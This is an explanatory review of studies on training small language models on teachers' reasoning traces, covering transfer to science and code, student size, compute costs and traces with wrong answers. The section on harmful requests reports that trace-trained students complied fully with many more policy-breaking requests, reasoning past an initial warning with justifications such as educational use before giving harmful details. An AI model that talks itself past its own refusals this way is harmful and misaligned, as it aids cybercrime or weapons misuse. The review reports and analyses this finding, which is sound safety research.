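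InternLM2.5-20B barely improved in mathematics, from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500, although training on mathematical traces raised it to 80.3%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its weaker starting knowledge, because the game shows a student how to search and check, but the student needs knowledge to apply those habits to. InternLM improved by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 13.2 on MMLU-Pro. Its GPQA score rose from 20.9% to 25.3%, but random guessing among four options gives 25%, so this isn't evidence that the model got better at science. The untrained model probably failed to give a usable answer to some questions, and training on any responses that end with a clear answer might have fixed that.

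This also complicates the results for the Qwen students, because no student was trained on Countdown solutions without the traces. Some of their improvement could come from practice in finishing a response properly. But the student trained on worked solutions had the same practice, and the 14B model still did better in science and code when trained on Countdown traces than on worked solutions.

### Missing facts and missing reasoning

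If traces without any science can raise science scores, student models must have been getting some questions wrong for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of the difficulty came from knowledge and how much from reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces for about 462,000 mathematics problems. They trained other copies on about 512,000 science and engineering questions, or on both sets.

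The first test used ten scientific benchmarks. Training on mathematical traces raised the Qwen student's score from 37.1% to 42.0%, while training on scientific traces raised it to 40.5%. The Llama student's score rose from 31.3% to 35.5% with mathematical traces and to 35.3% with scientific traces. Scientific traces were therefore no better overall than mathematical ones, although they helped more on GPQA.

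The next experiment supplied the missing facts directly:

1. A model answers a science question and writes out its reasoning.

2. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the facts used in that reasoning and writes each as a general statement, such as a definition or a chemical property, without mentioning the question or its answer.

3. The tested student gets these facts along with the original question.

The facts came either from the student's own reasoning or from DeepSeek-R1's. A student's own facts should add little because it produced them itself, and they made no clear difference for the models without trace training. Any improvement with DeepSeek-R1's facts should therefore come from information that the student lacked or did not retrieve. The table gives accuracy on GPQA.

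| Student | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before trace training | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, mathematical traces | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama, before trace training | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, mathematical traces | 36.2 | 53.8 |

Supplying facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised the Qwen model's score by 13.0 points and the Llama model's by 14.5, about twice as much as training on mathematical traces did (5.2 and 7.1 points). Combining the two raised scores by 19 to 25 points, so trace training helped even when the model had already been given the useful facts.

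Training on mathematical traces barely changed the Qwen student's score on LabBench, which tests biology research skills. The score was 30.9% before training and 30.2% after, or 41.4% and 41.2% with facts from DeepSeek-R1. Practice in mathematical reasoning helps little when a question mainly requires specialised knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a larger thinking budget helped existing reasoning models more on science questions that involve mathematics than on those that do not, so some apparent transfer to science may come from better calculation.

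The facts probably did more than fill gaps in knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 had chosen them while answering the same question, and knowing which facts matter can be a large part of the solution. Li, Liu and colleagues checked the facts from 300 traces by hand and found none that gave away part of an answer, but a relevant fact can still suggest a method. Some of the benefit attributed to knowledge in the experiment may therefore come from knowing where to start.

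A further test supports this reading. The researchers turned the facts in the mathematics students' reasoning into short quiz questions and tested the students' knowledge before and after trace training. On facts from GPQA questions, Qwen scored 72.3% before training and 73.0% after, while Llama scored 70.9% and 68.9%, so the mathematical traces had evidently not taught them new science. But the original Qwen model scored 63.7% on a version of MMLU-Pro when given the facts its mathematics-trained copy had used, compared with 59.0% when given the facts it had used itself. The trained copy had become better at recalling relevant facts, most of which the original model also knew.

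This would also account for much of the Countdown result. A student that tries one approach, checks it and tries another has more chances to recall something useful than one that writes down its first explanation. The same explanation fits the failure on InternLM, since a longer search can't recover what a model never learned. But Li, Liu and colleagues trained all their students on traces, and none on the same questions with answers alone. Their experiments can therefore explain why traces might help in a new field, but they don't test whether traces help more than answers do.

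### Smaller students kept the gain in mathematics but not in science

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison of traces and worked solutions with four sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the trace student's score minus the worked-solution student's, in percentage points.

| Student | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | −3.3 | −1.9 | −17.7 | −1.6 | −6.9 |
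| 4B | +11.9 | +5.8 | −0.3 | +2.4 | −8.2 |
| 8B | +12.7 | +8.6 | +3.4 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| 14B | +12.7 | +5.3 | +15.0 | +14.8 | −2.8 |

In mathematics, the trace gave the 4B student an advantage of nearly 12 points, which barely grew with model size. In graduate-level science and programming, a clear advantage appeared only at 14B. MMLU-Pro is an exception to this pattern, perhaps because it includes mathematics. A developer who tested the 4B or 8B student only on mathematics would have found a large benefit and could easily have expected a similar one in science and programming.

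After training on traces, the 1.7B student scored 9.4% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its responses averaged about 28,200 tokens, close to the limit, so most of them probably never reached an answer. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers. Training on worked solutions instead raised the 1.7B student's GPQA score from 14.3% to 27.1%, which is still close to guessing, so it seems to have learned little more than to choose an option. The 17.7-point gap between training on traces and training on worked solutions is therefore mostly due to unfinished responses, and is weak evidence about the student's knowledge of science.

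To find out what the small student had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the 1.7B and 14B students gave to each token in 11 long training responses. The 14B student's biggest advantage was on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning draws a conclusion or changes direction. The 1.7B student predicted the local calculations comparatively well, but was worse at predicting when to move from one step to the next. Eleven responses are a small sample, but the finding fits the endless checking in the number theory problem.

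An older family, Qwen2.5, showed a similar split after training on traces. The 3B model fell from 21.0% to 10.4% on GPQA, while the 7B model rose from 26.9% to 35.9%. Parameter count isn't a reliable guide across families, though. InternLM has 20 billion parameters but scored below Qwen3-8B on all five tests in the first table, both before and after trace training.

### Instructions, ordinary requests and harmful ones

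Worked solutions were better than traces for following instructions at every size in the table. They were also better for ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, where a separate model scores the quality of each response. Qwen3-14B scored 0.53 before training, 2.11 after worked solutions and 1.42 after traces (higher is better, with no fixed maximum). The long exploration in traces seems to add little when a request needs a clear, well-organised reply and no difficult reasoning.

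The difference was much larger for harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the students 300 requests that break AI companies' usage policies, such as asking for help with cybercrime or weapons. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as harmful. The untrained Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 23.3% after training on worked solutions and 53.7% after training on traces. Training on traces also substantially increased compliance in Qwen3-8B and InternLM, although all the training questions were about mathematics.

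The untrained model often refused in a sentence or two. The student trained on traces tended to begin its thinking with a warning, then give a justification for continuing, such as educational use, and finally provide the harmful details with caveats. A program that looked for such justifications found them in 6.3% of the untrained model's responses, 31.0% after training on worked solutions and 67.3% after training on traces. Ren and colleagues suggest that the student had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

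The two runs used the same questions and summaries, so the comparison is good evidence that the traces caused most of the increase. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the program flagged any response whose thinking contained more than two suspicious phrases, and a longer text is more likely to contain that many whatever the student is doing.

A more capable student might also comply more fully with harmful requests because it writes better answers. That seems unlikely to be the main reason here, since the worked-solution student wrote the better answers to ordinary requests but complied with harmful ones only slightly more often than the untrained model did. The starting models had not received the training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests that developers normally add before release. The experiment did not test whether that training would remove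 the effect.

### Agents on unfamiliar websites

In a test of web agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing, the control was much closer to a bare answer. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro carry out 3,000 tasks on six sites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They kept the 2,322 attempts that an automatic judge marked successful and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them one step at a time. At each step, the student saw the current page and learned to write the teacher's reasoning, averaging about 1,000 characters, followed by the next action. In the control, it learned to write only the action.

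The main test, WebArena, has 381 other tasks on self-hosted versions of the same kinds of site.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Actions with full reasoning | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

Training on actions alone, without the reasoning, raised the success rate by just 2.6 points, or about ten tasks. Three-quarters of the improvement from distillation thus depended on the reasoning. The 7.9-point difference between full reasoning and actions alone is only slightly larger than the uncertainty from a test of this size, so its exact value is doubtful.

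Cutting the reasoning short was worse than leaving it out. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop reasoning partway through and then had to act without a conclusion. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that students do poorly at new lengths when their training traces are missing too many steps.

A student can learn only from the reasoning its teacher writes down. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the resulting student completed only 24.4% of the tasks. Lù and Reddy think that more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden and that the student was given a summary. The teacher also succeeded less often with the larger budget, so the training examples differed in other ways too.

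The student trained on full reasoning transferred to unfamiliar sites. On simple tasks in ServiceNow, business software absent from the training data, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. On harder ServiceNow tasks it rose from 2.2% to 9.7%, and it also improved on two other collections of web tasks. But Lù and Reddy report the actions-only student's results only on WebArena, whose sites supplied the training data. Practice with forms, menus and tables might have produced much of the 18-point gain on simple ServiceNow tasks without any written reasoning. Testing the actions-only student on the same tasks would settle this.

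## How large the student must be

In tests by Ren's group, only the 14-billion-parameter student gained a clear advantage in graduate-level science from mathematics traces. Boizard and colleagues used far more training data to compare five student sizes, and found that the size at which traces start to help depends on the test and on the range of training questions.

### After training on mathematics alone

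The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered 300,000 mathematics questions twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters then trained for one epoch on one of the two sets of responses. The responses written with reasoning mode off could still contain full worked solutions.

Twelve of the 18 benchmarks form four groups of three. The general multiple-choice group tests everyday reasoning and factual knowledge. In the general open-ended group, the student must find an answer in a passage in two tests and follow instructions, such as a word limit, in the third. The other two groups cover mathematics in the same two formats. Each cell in the table gives the control student's average score, then the trace student's.

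| Student | General, multiple-choice | General, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.7 / 30.8 | 31.8 / 8.2 | 28.2 / 20.0 | 14.5 / 9.2 |
| 1.5B | 62.9 / 54.8 | 50.8 / 38.3 | 49.7 / 51.9 | 36.5 / 39.7 |
| 3B | 70.0 / 69.5 | 59.8 / 48.6 | 65.2 / 72.2 | 45.5 / 57.5 |
| 7B | 76.5 / 83.2 | 66.5 / 60.4 | 78.9 / 87.3 | 59.6 / 73.6 |
| 14B | 81.5 / 90.3 | 70.8 / 69.2 | 83.8 / 91.4 | 66.3 / 81.3 |

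In mathematics, training on reasoning traces helped every student of 1.5B parameters or more. On the general multiple-choice tests, a domain these students had not trained on, those trained on traces scored much lower than those trained on final answers at 0.5B, about the same at 3B, and nearly 9 points higher at 14B. On the general open-ended tests, students trained on traces scored lower at every size, but the gap at 14B was only 1.6 points, little more than the typical error of the language models that graded the answers.

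At 3B parameters, training on traces raised scores on open-ended mathematics by 12 points but lowered them on general open-ended tests by 11, so mathematics scores alone would again have been misleading.

The 0.5B student trained on reasoning traces scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing on the general multiple-choice tests. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer, as with the 1.7B student in the study by Ren's group.

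The losses on open-ended tests are harder to explain, because they persist in students that do well elsewhere. When the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, a long search may do little except give the student more chances to stray from the passage. The instruction-following test may also lower the average, since Ren's group found that worked solutions taught instruction following better than traces did at every student size.

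### With a broader set of training questions

Boizard and colleagues also trained students on 1.3 million questions about many subjects, again with two responses from the same teacher. The table gives the trace student's score minus the control student's.

| Student | General, multiple-choice | General, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −6.1 | +16.4 | +1.3 | +4.7 |
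| 1.5B | −0.2 | +23.5 | +14.8 | +19.6 |
| 3B | +3.6 | +12.5 | +10.6 | +15.5 |
| 7B | +5.2 | +14.0 | +21.8 | +21.3 |
| 14B | +8.1 | +8.1 | +14.7 | +21.1 |

With broad training data, students trained on traces outperformed those trained on final answers alone in 18 of these 20 comparisons, compared with 10 of 20 when the training data covered only mathematics. The difference was largest for the smallest student on general open-ended tests, where it scored 41.3% after training on broad traces and 8.2% after training on mathematical ones.

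Boizard and colleagues blame the trace format for the losses after mathematical training, because control students trained on the same questions had no such losses. But the same format improved results on the same tests when the training questions were broader. The losses seem to occur only when long traces are combined with a narrow range of questions. The amount of training may also matter, since the broad set had more than four times as many examples.

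The broad runs are weaker evidence about transfer to unseen fields because their training questions already covered many subjects. Their control responses also vary more in how much working they show. The response to a question about the material in microwave isolators is one sentence that names ferrite, which is close to a bare answer, while the response to a mathematics problem may be a page of algebra.

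The broad control was also surprisingly weak. At 14B, it scored 66.1% on general open-ended tests, while the control student trained only on mathematics scored 70.8%. The broad trace student's lead is 8.1 points over the broad control but only 3.4 over the mathematics-only control.

Boizard and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and Gemma 3 students of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. They report the same overall pattern, but they trained these students on 200,000 general questions, so they did not retest the crossover after mathematical training.

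### What the same budget could buy

All the scores so far compare students of equal size. Traces in these experiments were 5 to 20 times as long as the control responses, so a developer who chooses them gives up the chance to train a larger student on short responses for the same money. Training takes roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

arithmetic operations. The true figure rises somewhat faster with long texts, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

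Suppose that traces make the training text ten times as long, and that training a 1B student on short responses takes one unit of compute. Training a 3B student then takes 3 units on short responses and 30 on traces. Training a 7B student on short responses takes 7 units, less than a quarter of the compute needed to train the 3B student on traces.

After broad training, the 3B trace student outscored the 3B control on general multiple-choice tests, 75.6% to 72.0%, but the 7B control scored 79.1%. Boizard and colleagues estimate that a 7B control needs about a fifth of the training computation of a 3B trace student to reach similar accuracy. The difference in computation was smaller on open-ended mathematics. The 7B control scored 45.0% and the 1.5B trace student 43.7%, and the trace student took 1.6 times as much computation to train.

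Boizard and colleagues conclude that training on short responses usually gives the best accuracy for a given amount of training compute, and that training on traces is competitive mainly on open-ended tests with students of 7B parameters or more. For high scores, though, this conclusion depends on extrapolation. On open-ended mathematics, the 3B trace student (55.4%) already beat the largest short-response control, at 14B (53.6%), and the 14B trace student reached 74.7%. With traces ten times as long, a control would need about 140 billion parameters to use as much training compute as the 14B trace student. They trained no control that large, and instead extended curves fitted to the five sizes they had.

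Their calculations also leave out the compute the teacher uses to generate training data. A trace ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute, so including it would make traces look worse unless the developer reused them for many students.

Students rank differently when compared by computation at test time, which may matter more than training computation for a student that will answer millions of questions. Trace students wrote about 7 times as much as controls on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple-choice ones, where a control can answer in a few words. On multiple-choice questions about code, a 3B trace student used ten times the computation of a 7B control with similar accuracy. On summarising code, a 7B trace student matched a control that used the same amount of computation at test time.

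Boizard and colleagues used pairs of tests like these in law, code and physics, one multiple-choice and one open-ended, to separate the effect of format from that of subject. In all three fields, traces came close to justifying their extra compute on the open-ended test but not on the multiple-choice one. This finding concerns compute after broad training, so it does not conflict with the crossover after mathematical training, where traces did better on general multiple-choice tests than on open-ended ones.

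Small students also waste more of their output on wrong responses. Wrong responses were about twice as long as correct ones at 0.5B, and 1.5 times as long at 14B. If a correct response took 1,000 tokens at either size, then at the trace students' accuracies on open-ended mathematics (22.4% and 74.7%), the small student would average about 1,780 tokens per question and the large one about 1,130. Boizard and colleagues tried cutting off responses that grew too long, but the loss of accuracy cancelled the saving.

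A developer may care more about memory or speed than about total computation. A small student trained on reasoning steps fits on a device that can't hold a larger model, but a larger student trained only on final answers starts its answer sooner.

None of the comparisons at equal training compute covers students trained only on mathematics. On general open-ended tests, the trace students trained only on mathematics already trailed controls of the same size, so adjusting for compute would put them further behind. On general multiple-choice tests, the 7B trace student (83.2%) beat even the 14B control (81.5%), so doubling the control's size did not make up for the missing traces, though the control probably still took less compute to train.

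### Using traces for part of the training

A developer can also give the student traces for only some of the questions. Boizard and colleagues tried this in two ways with the broad question set. In sequential training, the student learned from short responses first and traces afterwards, while in mixed training it got both in random order.

With sequential training, a 25% share of traces gave most of the improvement of training on traces alone, except for the 0.5B and 1.5B students on general multiple-choice tests. If traces are ten times as long as short responses, this mixture contains 0.75 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 units of text for every 10 in a traces-only set, so training takes about a third as much compute. The student still writes long responses when tested because it trained on traces last.

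Mixed training instead let students improve in mathematics while keeping their responses short, as long as traces made up 25% to 50% of the data. Above 50%, students wrote long traces for nearly everything and no longer saved compute at test time. At 75%, they were also slightly less accurate than students that had received the same share of traces in sequence.

Each mixture used the same number of examples and the same batch size, so the number of updates cannot explain these gains. But all the students trained on broad questions, so it remains untested whether a 25% share of mathematical traces would protect a small student's general skills, although full traces did the most harm there.

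### Small students and strong teachers

Most other research on student size tests students only in the field their training questions came from. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on problems from MATH and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Some of those sets are much harder than MATH and one is easier, but none covers a field other than mathematics.

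QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that explores and checks at length, wrote the long traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones, which are worked solutions. A second experiment compared worked solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with those from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. In each experiment, students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved. The table gives average scores over the five test sets, and its last column shows how much better or worse a student did with the large teacher than with the small one.

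| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | +0.5 |
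| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | +4.3 |

Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. It is clearest at 1.5 billion parameters, where the student trained on long traces scored 10.7 points lower than the one trained on short traces on the 5,000 test problems of MATH itself.

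The largest student benefited much more from long traces on hard problems. The 32B student gained only 2.4 points on MATH, but 13.2 on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, and 30 on AIME 2024, though those 30 points represent only nine more correct answers. Testing only on problems like those in training would have missed most of the benefit.

The evidence that small students need small teachers is much weaker. The 0.5B student lost 3.5 points with the large teacher, but 2.5 of those come from AMC 2023, where it solved five fewer of the 40 problems. With pairs of teachers from the Llama and Gemma families, the same student lost less than one point on average.

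A student's knowledge of the field seems to matter as well as its size. A 1.5B student already specialised in mathematics had a smaller learnability gap than the general-purpose 1.5B student. Models trained only to continue text had a larger gap than versions also trained to follow instructions. A mismatch in style between teacher and student may also contribute to the gap.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also suggests that small students can learn from much larger teachers when the training texts are short. The researchers limited texts to 256 tokens and mostly trained students to match the teacher's token probabilities. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised a 0.5B student's average score in mathematics by 10.4 points and a 7B student's by only 0.2. Stronger teachers did not reliably produce better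 students. These tests also covered only the field the students were trained in, and none compared training on reasoning traces with training on final answers.

### How much trace data a small student needs

Li, Yue and colleagues found the crossover between 3B and 7B parameters, even in mathematics, but Boizard and colleagues found that 1.5B students already gained from mathematical traces. The amount of data is a likely reason for the difference, because the first group used about 5,400 long traces and the second used 300,000.

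In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the number of traces. They trained nine students, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematical traces by DeepSeek-R1, and tested them only on mathematics. They didn't train any students on short responses for comparison, so their scores show only whether training on traces beats no training.

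With 8,000 traces, students generally got worse. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. More data reversed the loss in most students, and large ones recovered sooner. The 14B student was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5B student had only just passed its starting score after 32,000. The two weakest students never recovered. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

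*The Valley of Code Reasoning* reports the same fall and rise for two small students trained on increasing numbers of competitive programming traces. Again, the tests were in the same field as the training.

Luo and colleagues think that students learn to imitate the style of long reasoning before they can reason well. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of responses in which Qwen students reconsidered their work rose from below 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5B and 3B students, such responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. Longer responses create more opportunities for mistakes, which can then cause errors in later steps.

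The students also did sums with 5 to 15 operations, which tested this without difficult mathematics. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7B student's accuracy fell by 30%, and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. On one sum, the untrained 3B student correctly added 59 to 11,250 near the end and reached the right total, 11,440. After training on 8,000 traces, it split that addition into smaller steps, wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290, and finished with 11,430. It checked the sum several times and repeated the mistake. After 64,000 traces, it got the right total and confirmed it by other methods.

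The example fits the explanation, but accuracy and length changed together in these tests, so the tests don't prove that length caused the errors. The student may instead have become worse at arithmetic. The repeated mistake also shows why checking may not help a small student, since a check helps only if the student is unlikely to make the same mistake again.

The training schedule may also explain the fall. Luo and colleagues used batches of 8 examples for the smallest set and 128 for the two largest, with the same peak learning rate. All runs made about 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but the smaller batches made these updates much noisier for students with little data. Having few distinct traces need not harm a large student, since the 14B student of Ren's group improved greatly with only 2,500.

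A student that scores low after trace training may still have learned something useful. When Luo and colleagues trained the 0.5B student on 128,000 traces and then continued with outcome reward, it overtook the version trained without traces.

### When any distillation makes the student worse

Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation had mostly lowered students' scores in the mathematics experiments of Li, Yue and colleagues. The students were already instruction-tuned and had probably been trained heavily on mathematics, so a few thousand more solutions added little and could disrupt what they had already learned.

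The losses also cast doubt on a remedy that Li, Yue and colleagues proposed. They mixed one long trace with every four short ones, and the 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone and 40.3% for long ones alone. Mixing traces from large and small teachers brought a similar gain. But the mixed runs used batches ten times as large for the same number of passes over the data, so they made a tenth as many updates.

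When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7B student on the large teacher's solutions alone, using the same large batches, it did at least as well as with the mixture of teachers. The mixture had apparently helped mainly by changing the student less. They did not repeat this check for the mixture of long and short traces. The objection does not apply to the mixtures of Boizard and colleagues, who kept the batch size fixed.

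To test teachers more fairly, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard that the students had not already mastered. On each task, the teachers' average accuracy, with solved examples in the prompt, was at least 30 points above the students'. They trained a student on at most 150 solved questions from each task and tested it on other questions from the same task, so these experiments don't test transfer to unseen domains.

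The table gives average accuracy over the 15 tasks. The scores before training cover all the questions, but the scores after training cover only the test questions, so the gains are approximate.

| Student | Before training | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.1 | 82.6 |

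Even the 0.5B student roughly doubled its score, and it did slightly better with the teacher that had harmed small students in mathematics. But that teacher's traces were probably much shorter here than in mathematics. The 0.5B student wrote an average of 449 tokens after learning from it and 299 after learning from the other teacher. In Li, Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the averages were about 3,400 and 600. The BIG-Bench Hard results therefore show that a small student can learn from a strong teacher, but they provide little evidence on whether it can learn from very long traces.

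When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did better too, largely because it supplied more correct examples. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the 72B teacher solved 90 training questions and the 14B teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. The difference shrank to 3.3 points when both groups trained only on questions both teachers had solved.

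Distillation sometimes failed even when the gap between teacher and student was large. Depending on the pair of teachers, it did not improve some students on four or five of the 15 tasks. It was even less reliable on three further tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points. Training on any of the four teachers' traces reduced the 7B student's accuracy at counting objects in a list from 82% to between 40% and 56%.

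Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest comparing teacher and student on the target task before any training. None of the mathematics tests met their 30-point rule, which is consistent with the losses on those tests. The rule may be too strict for developers with more data or a stronger teacher, since Luo and colleagues raised a 14B student's mathematics score by 16 points with 32,000 traces. The rule is less useful for an unseen field, because a gap on the source task does not show whether training on traces from that task will improve or damage the student's other skills.

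## Which features of a trace do the teaching

A trace could teach a student the content of its steps, such as a formula or the result of a calculation. It could also teach a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts, carrying results forward, checking them and switching methods when one fails. In experiments by Ren's group, training on arithmetic-game traces improved science and programming scores, which suggests that a way of working can carry over to a new field. Other researchers have studied what traces teach by training students on traces that contain mistakes.

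A trace can go wrong in three ways, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another. The final answer might be wrong even though most of the work is right. In the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, a trace could have the correct step 48 ÷ 2 = 24 followed by 48 + 24 = 62. The steps might instead be wrong throughout, with invented numbers or formulas. Or every step might be correct but out of order, so that the check 72 − 48 = 24 appears before the step that calculates 72.

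### Traces that end in a wrong answer

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model, Qwen3-4B, answer each of 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times. They sorted the 48,000 responses into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, and trained separate copies of each student model on the two sets. The teacher's thinking mode was off and its traces averaged about 1,300 tokens, so most were closer to worked solutions than to long exploratory traces.

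The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and on three tests in other fields (MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench).

| Student | Mathematics: untrained | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Other fields: untrained | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
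| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

In mathematics, only the Llama student lost more than about a point when trained on incorrect traces instead of correct ones. In the other fields, students trained on incorrect traces did as well as those trained on correct ones or scored within a point of them.

Yu and colleagues then trained two students on science questions and tested them on mathematics. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.6% after correct science traces and 43.7% after incorrect ones, both slightly above its 42.8% after correct mathematical traces. The 1.7B student showed the same pattern, with 27.2% and 26.8%. On three tests outside mathematics, the 4B student rose from 23.4% to 37.6% with correct science traces and 38.5% with incorrect ones. For these students, the subject of the traces and the correctness of their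 final answers both made little difference.

Some of this apparently strong evidence for a transferable way of working may have a simpler explanation, given the students' starting scores. Three of the four students had been trained only to continue text, and Qwen3-4B started at 16.2% on GPQA, which is below chance. Like InternLM in the experiments by Ren's group, it may have gained partly by learning to finish a response, which a student can learn just as well from a trace with a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues did not train any students on final answers alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from learning to finish.

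The incorrect traces also came from harder questions on average, because a question the teacher usually gets wrong adds more traces to the incorrect set. Practice on harder questions may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

Two other results are harder to explain by format alone. After training on wrong answers to a set of questions, Qwen3-4B solved 34.6% of those same questions, 21.5 points more than before, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B gained about as much in mathematics from many traces for 444 problems it could already solve as from traces for 3,000 random problems, so learning how to solve particular problems can't have contributed much to that gain.

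Yu and colleagues also compared the students' activations as they processed the same 128 mathematics problems and reference solutions. Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for patterns that match apart from rotation and scale. By this measure, the student trained on correct traces and the student trained on incorrect traces had nearly identical activations, but their similarity to the untrained model was only about 0.4. A student trained on a different collection of mathematical solutions had a similarity of 0.41 to the student trained on correct traces.

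The source of the text therefore changed the student much more than the correctness of the answers did. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the students trained on correct and incorrect traces had learned the same pattern of reasoning. But the two sets of traces also shared a teacher, a set of questions and a writing style, any of which could have made the students similar.

### How wrong the incorrect traces were

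One example problem from Yu and colleagues is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace cancels the terms properly but starts and ends one term too late, which gives 503/2. A student model could still learn almost everything it needs from that trace. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are like this, so their result is mainly about local slips.

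A correct answer doesn't guarantee good steps either. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, inspected small samples of traces by hand. Of ten traces by Gemma 2 27B with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these flawed traces, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain conditions. It counted some choices more than once and missed others, but still reached the correct total of 9. Sorting traces by final answer therefore separates good reasoning from bad only roughly, so one would expect a small difference between the two groups.

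Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning from Mistakes* that incorrect traces transfer better than correct ones. They trained five students on mathematical traces by Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% in mathematics whether it was trained on correct or incorrect traces, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 32.7% after correct traces and 53.7% after incorrect ones. The other four students also scored 13 to 20 points higher on MMLU-Pro after incorrect traces.

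Tian and colleagues argue that errors are more varied than correct solutions, so a student that learns from them is less likely to pick up shortcuts. The results of Yu and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-7B, make this doubtful. Their student scored 48.7% on MMLU-Pro after incorrect traces, not far from the 53.7% reported above. After correct traces it scored 50.6%, much higher than the 32.7%. The 32.7% is therefore the unusual result, which suggests that something about that set of correct traces held the student back.

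The labels on the incorrect traces also suggest this. Tian and colleagues had another model classify 3,660 of them by type of error, and it put 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System", 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation errors. If "Evaluation System" covers faults in how the answer was marked, most of these traces may have contained sound reasoning.

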